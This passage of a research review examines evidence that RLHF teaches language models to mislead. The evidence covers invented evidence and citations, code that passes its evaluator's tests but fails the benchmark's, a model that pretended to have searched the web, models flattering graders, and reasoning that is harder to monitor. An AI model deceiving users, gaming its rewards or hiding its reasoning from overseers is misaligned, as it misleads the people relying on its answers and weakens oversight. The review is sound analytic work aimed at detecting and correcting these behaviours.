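People approved more answers after training, although the models were right hardly more often. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. People also tried at least as hard with the trained models. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

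Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and afterwards people found them more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to favor the wrong answer. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

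Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This is evidence for reward hacking because the reward changed while the starting model and method stayed the same.

The researchers have much less evidence of concealment. They tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no internal signal that its answers were wrong, or the probe may have missed it.

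### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, neither reward model was given the passage, so they could reward correct answers only as far as correctness could be guessed from the argument. The language model was given only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer.

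Although a model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, it can still learn to make its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, their models stuck to a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training as reward rose. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but another run doesn't fit that explanation. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step was evidently enough to remove the hacking, and the full text accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

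Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments but not the study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively when it is wrong, as some of the more accurate models in Zhu and colleagues' study seemed to. The criticism from Chandna and colleagues also applies less to the programming result. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

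In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They argue that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power, and that people grading answers rarely have time to check a long reference. The second point describes much of the grading in this field fairly well, including grading by the AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested without the cited papers. The 24-point rise on reading questions is therefore best understood as what can happen when the grader can't see the source and the model has too little text to find the answer, and it is poor evidence about RLHF in general.

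### Comparing what a model states with what it represents

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating error from concealment. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth.

In the researchers' test, an AI assistant helped a shopper choose among three products. The researchers controlled what the assistant was told about a feature the shopper wanted in the cheapest one. For Llama-3-8B, RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction had the following effect.

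| What the assistant was told | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Ignorance can't explain the last row, because the right answer was in the prompt. To find out whether training had confused the model, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature separately, as a multiple-choice question, and took the probability it gave to each option as its belief. They then calculated

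index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that consistently lied would also score near 0, but its claims and beliefs would be negatively correlated. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the model less committed to reporting the truth but didn't make its beliefs much less accurate.

That is stronger evidence than a rise in false statements alone. But a model that had learned to say yes to every shopper would also score near 1, whatever it believed. Such indifference misleads the shopper just as badly, though it isn't the same as representing the truth and working to hide it. The experiment also used a small model in an invented shop, and none of its claims had citations.

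### Naboulsi's study of invented citations

Naboulsi looked for reward hacking in citations themselves and registered predictions before the data existed. The study used 900 questions, 300 each in American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions had a well-known source and 100 had a real but obscure source with 2 to 49 citations. The other 100 had no correct source, so any citation given as the correct source had to be wrong.

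Twelve open models answered questions without search tools. They came from three families, two based on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and one on OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each family included the raw model and versions from three successive stages of post-training. Every model answered every question under four prompts, which added either no instruction, a request for at least two citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request for a long answer with no mention of sources. The models produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases, and an AI judge with web search then examined all those the databases couldn't confirm.

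#### The rise with post-training

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for raw models to 56.7% for fully trained ones. The registered procedure gives 49.8% for fully trained models, but it relied on database matches that later proved unreliable.

Raw models are a poor baseline for honesty because they rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of the raw OLMo model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the released version's, so the low starting figure partly reflects a lack of citations.

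The timing of the rise also does not fit reward hacking well. Compared with the raw models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference tuning, and they did not change further in the final stage. Most of the increase therefore came while the models were imitating example answers and earned no reward for pleasing a rater. However, those answers could have passed on habits from models trained on preferences.

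#### What asking for citations does

| | No added instruction | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, which is the interaction, and this difference was similar in all three fields. Answer length doesn't explain the result, although longer answers have room for more citations. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of answers contained an invented citation, about 28 points fewer than when the prompt asked for citations. Under the registered procedure, that gap is 13 points.

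Naboulsi later added three models, for a total of 15. The interaction fell to 41.5 points, and the post-trained models behaved almost exactly as before. The rate of invented citations in one of the new models, the raw version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations, so not all raw models invent fewer citations on request.

Part of the effect arises because an answer counts as containing an invention if any of its citations is invented, so answers with more citations have more chances to fail. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the interaction's odds ratio on 15 models from 6.75 to 2.28.

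#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent citations because training rewards it, the habit should grow fastest on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With 12 models, the extra rise on those questions was too small to distinguish from zero, and the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect Naboulsi was looking for. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

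Instruction-following could account for much of what is left. Post-training teaches models to do as they are asked, so a model that can't look anything up may answer a request for two citations by writing two plausible ones, whether or not any reward ever favored false references. The length control doesn't test this explanation.

#### A preference model that counts

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on four surface features of citations: their number, their format, and how plausible the author names and journals looked. The model had no information about whether a source existed. In pairs of answers from a family left out of its training, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the raw model's 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference was almost entirely for more citations.

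The 86% shows that a grader who counts references would favor the models that invent more of them, but not that any developer used such a grader. Half the training data were raw answers and half were post-trained, so the preference model appears to have learned to tell the two apart rather than learned from anyone's votes. If so, the result mainly confirms that post-trained models in another family also cite more.

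#### A signal inside the model

In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on true and false general statements couldn't tell real citations from invented ones, but a probe trained on citations could. Given one real and one invented citation from questions it hadn't seen, the citation probe ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, and question difficulty didn't explain this.

The model's internal activity therefore differs between real and invented citations. Concealment requires such a difference, but the difference is far from enough to show concealment. It could reflect how familiar a title is, for instance, and the model may not use it when generating text.

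The absolute rates in all these results are rough. In a hard sample of 150 citations, Naboulsi, the only labeler, judged that about 22% of those the full checking procedure had flagged as invented were not invented. The AI judge also became harsher partway through the work. The difference between raw and post-trained models is too large for these errors to explain.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

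Naboulsi compared existing models, whose training differed in many ways. To isolate the effect of the reward, a researcher would train copies of one fine-tuned model with different rewards, using the same questions and the same number of steps.

| Copy | What citations earn |
|---|---|
| Counted | Every citation earns credit, unchecked |
| Checked | A citation earns credit only if it exists and supports the claim |
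| Ignored | Citations don't affect the reward |

If reward hacking explains the invented references, the counted copy should invent the most on new questions and the checked copy the fewest. If the copies are simply following instructions, they should invent references at similar rates when asked for sources. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40%, the researcher would need about 390 questions per copy. Chance also affects each training run, so the researcher would need several runs of each kind.

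Because so much of Naboulsi's rise came with supervised fine-tuning, a second comparison should vary the example answers. In one set, every answer could cite something, while another set could include answers that state they have no source.

The researcher could also use the same copies to test for concealment by asking each one, in a fresh conversation, whether the references it had cited were real. If the counted copy recognized its inventions as often as the ignored copy but still produced more of them, training would have changed what it reports without changing its knowledge. Recognizing an invention afterwards doesn't prove that the information was active during writing. To test that, the researcher could strengthen the internal signal that Naboulsi's probe detected and see whether the model stopped citing.

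Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Wen and colleagues compared a reward for approval with a reward for correctness, and Arunkumar and colleagues varied the reward for explanations in an artificial task. Neither study measured invented references.

### Evidence from leading models

The clearest case in a commercial model is GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI statement reposted on a Lemmy forum, a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and said it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release.

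In this case, a developer with access to the training process traced a model's false appearance of having done research to a particular reward. That is better evidence of reward hacking than a comparison of finished models, though the statement doesn't describe a matching training run without the bug. The conversation also contained a record of what the model had done, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

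OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior among the deceptions it tracks, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was still present in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies by GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. At that rate, most users would never see it, but it would occur regularly in a product with many millions of conversations.

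Other system cards give less specific evidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which count wrong citations as one kind of invented fact, along with wrong dates and events. The models have no web search during the tests. Such a score can't separate invented sources from other mistakes or show what caused them.

The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The overview gives no rate for invented sources. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and better able to control that reasoning. This makes reading the model's reasoning, one of the main ways of detecting concealment, less reliable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts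 some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who pointed out that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

According to Naboulsi, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a frontier-scale model to exploit its rewards, using 80 training environments they knew to be exploitable. Bad behavior spread well beyond those environments, and the model's reasoning showed signs of flattering its grader in 27% of episodes. Yet the model scored about as well as before on standard alignment tests. The experiment didn't involve citations, but it shows that reward hacking can spread in a large model and that routine tests can miss it.

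### Changing what a bad citation earns

A developer doesn't have to settle the cause before changing the incentive. Suppose an accepted citation earns 1 point, a rejected one loses a penalty L, and an unsupported citation has a chance a of getting through. Its expected reward is

a − (1 − a) × L

The table assumes that a checker catches 80% of unsupported citations and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones.

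| Grading | Unsupported citation earns | Supported citation earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the sources | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One citation in 20 is checked at random | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| One in 20 is checked, penalty of 24 | 0.00 | 0.875 |
| Every citation is checked | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Every citation is checked, penalty of 1 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

If leaving out a citation earns nothing, a model does better to cite badly whenever the middle column is above zero.

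Most of the benefit comes from letting the grader open the sources. Chandna and colleagues' replication supports this, since accuracy rose far more when the full passage was available. But the model and its grader both received the passage, so the gain can't all be credited to the grader. Access alone also isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, probably because three minutes is too short to check 5,000 tokens properly. A grader needs either the relevant extract or more time.

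Random audits require less checking, but they need very large penalties. In the third row, most bad citations still earn full marks and a few lose heavily, which makes the training signal noisy. Auditing by answer instead of by citation helps. If five of an answer's 20 citations are bad, a random check of three will include at least one bad citation 60% of the time.

Auditors can also look for problems before release. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for misbehavior. They report that this would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But for GPT-5.4, the method forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the real rate, mostly because the simulation didn't match the production environment closely enough. Because the behavior is rare, an auditor would have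 to read about 8,500 random replies, even at the real rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing a case.

Penalizing invented references is attractive because software can do much of the checking, but the software has to be accurate. In a first sample of 50 citations, Naboulsi's database lookup agreed with the hand labels only 46% of the time. Adding the AI judge raised agreement to 96%, but on the harder sample, about one in five citations flagged as invented were not. A model trained with those errors would learn to avoid obscure papers, including real ones that suit the claim better than famous ones. It could also escape the penalty by citing a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim.

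A model also needs an acceptable alternative to citing badly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so preference training teaches confident assertion. Giving credit for "I found no source for this" would counter that, provided the credit is more than the table shows for a bad citation and less than it shows for a good one. If nobody opens the sources, good and bad citations receive the same reward, so any credit large enough to discourage bad citations would discourage good ones equally.

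Even with good checking, too much credit for admitting failure makes a model give up early. If every citation is checked and the penalty is 1, a model that gets no credit for admitting failure should cite a source when it has at least a 43% chance of supporting the claim. A credit of 0.3 raises that threshold to 64%, so readers lose some good citations.

Some evidence suggests that permission to be uncertain is enough to make models cite less. When Naboulsi's prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. That figure doesn't show whether the missing citations were mostly false. A developer who trains a model with credit for reporting "no source found" could check by giving it search tools and mixing questions that have no source with questions that have a real but obscure one. A model that reports "no source found"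 equally often on both has learned to get the credit without searching.
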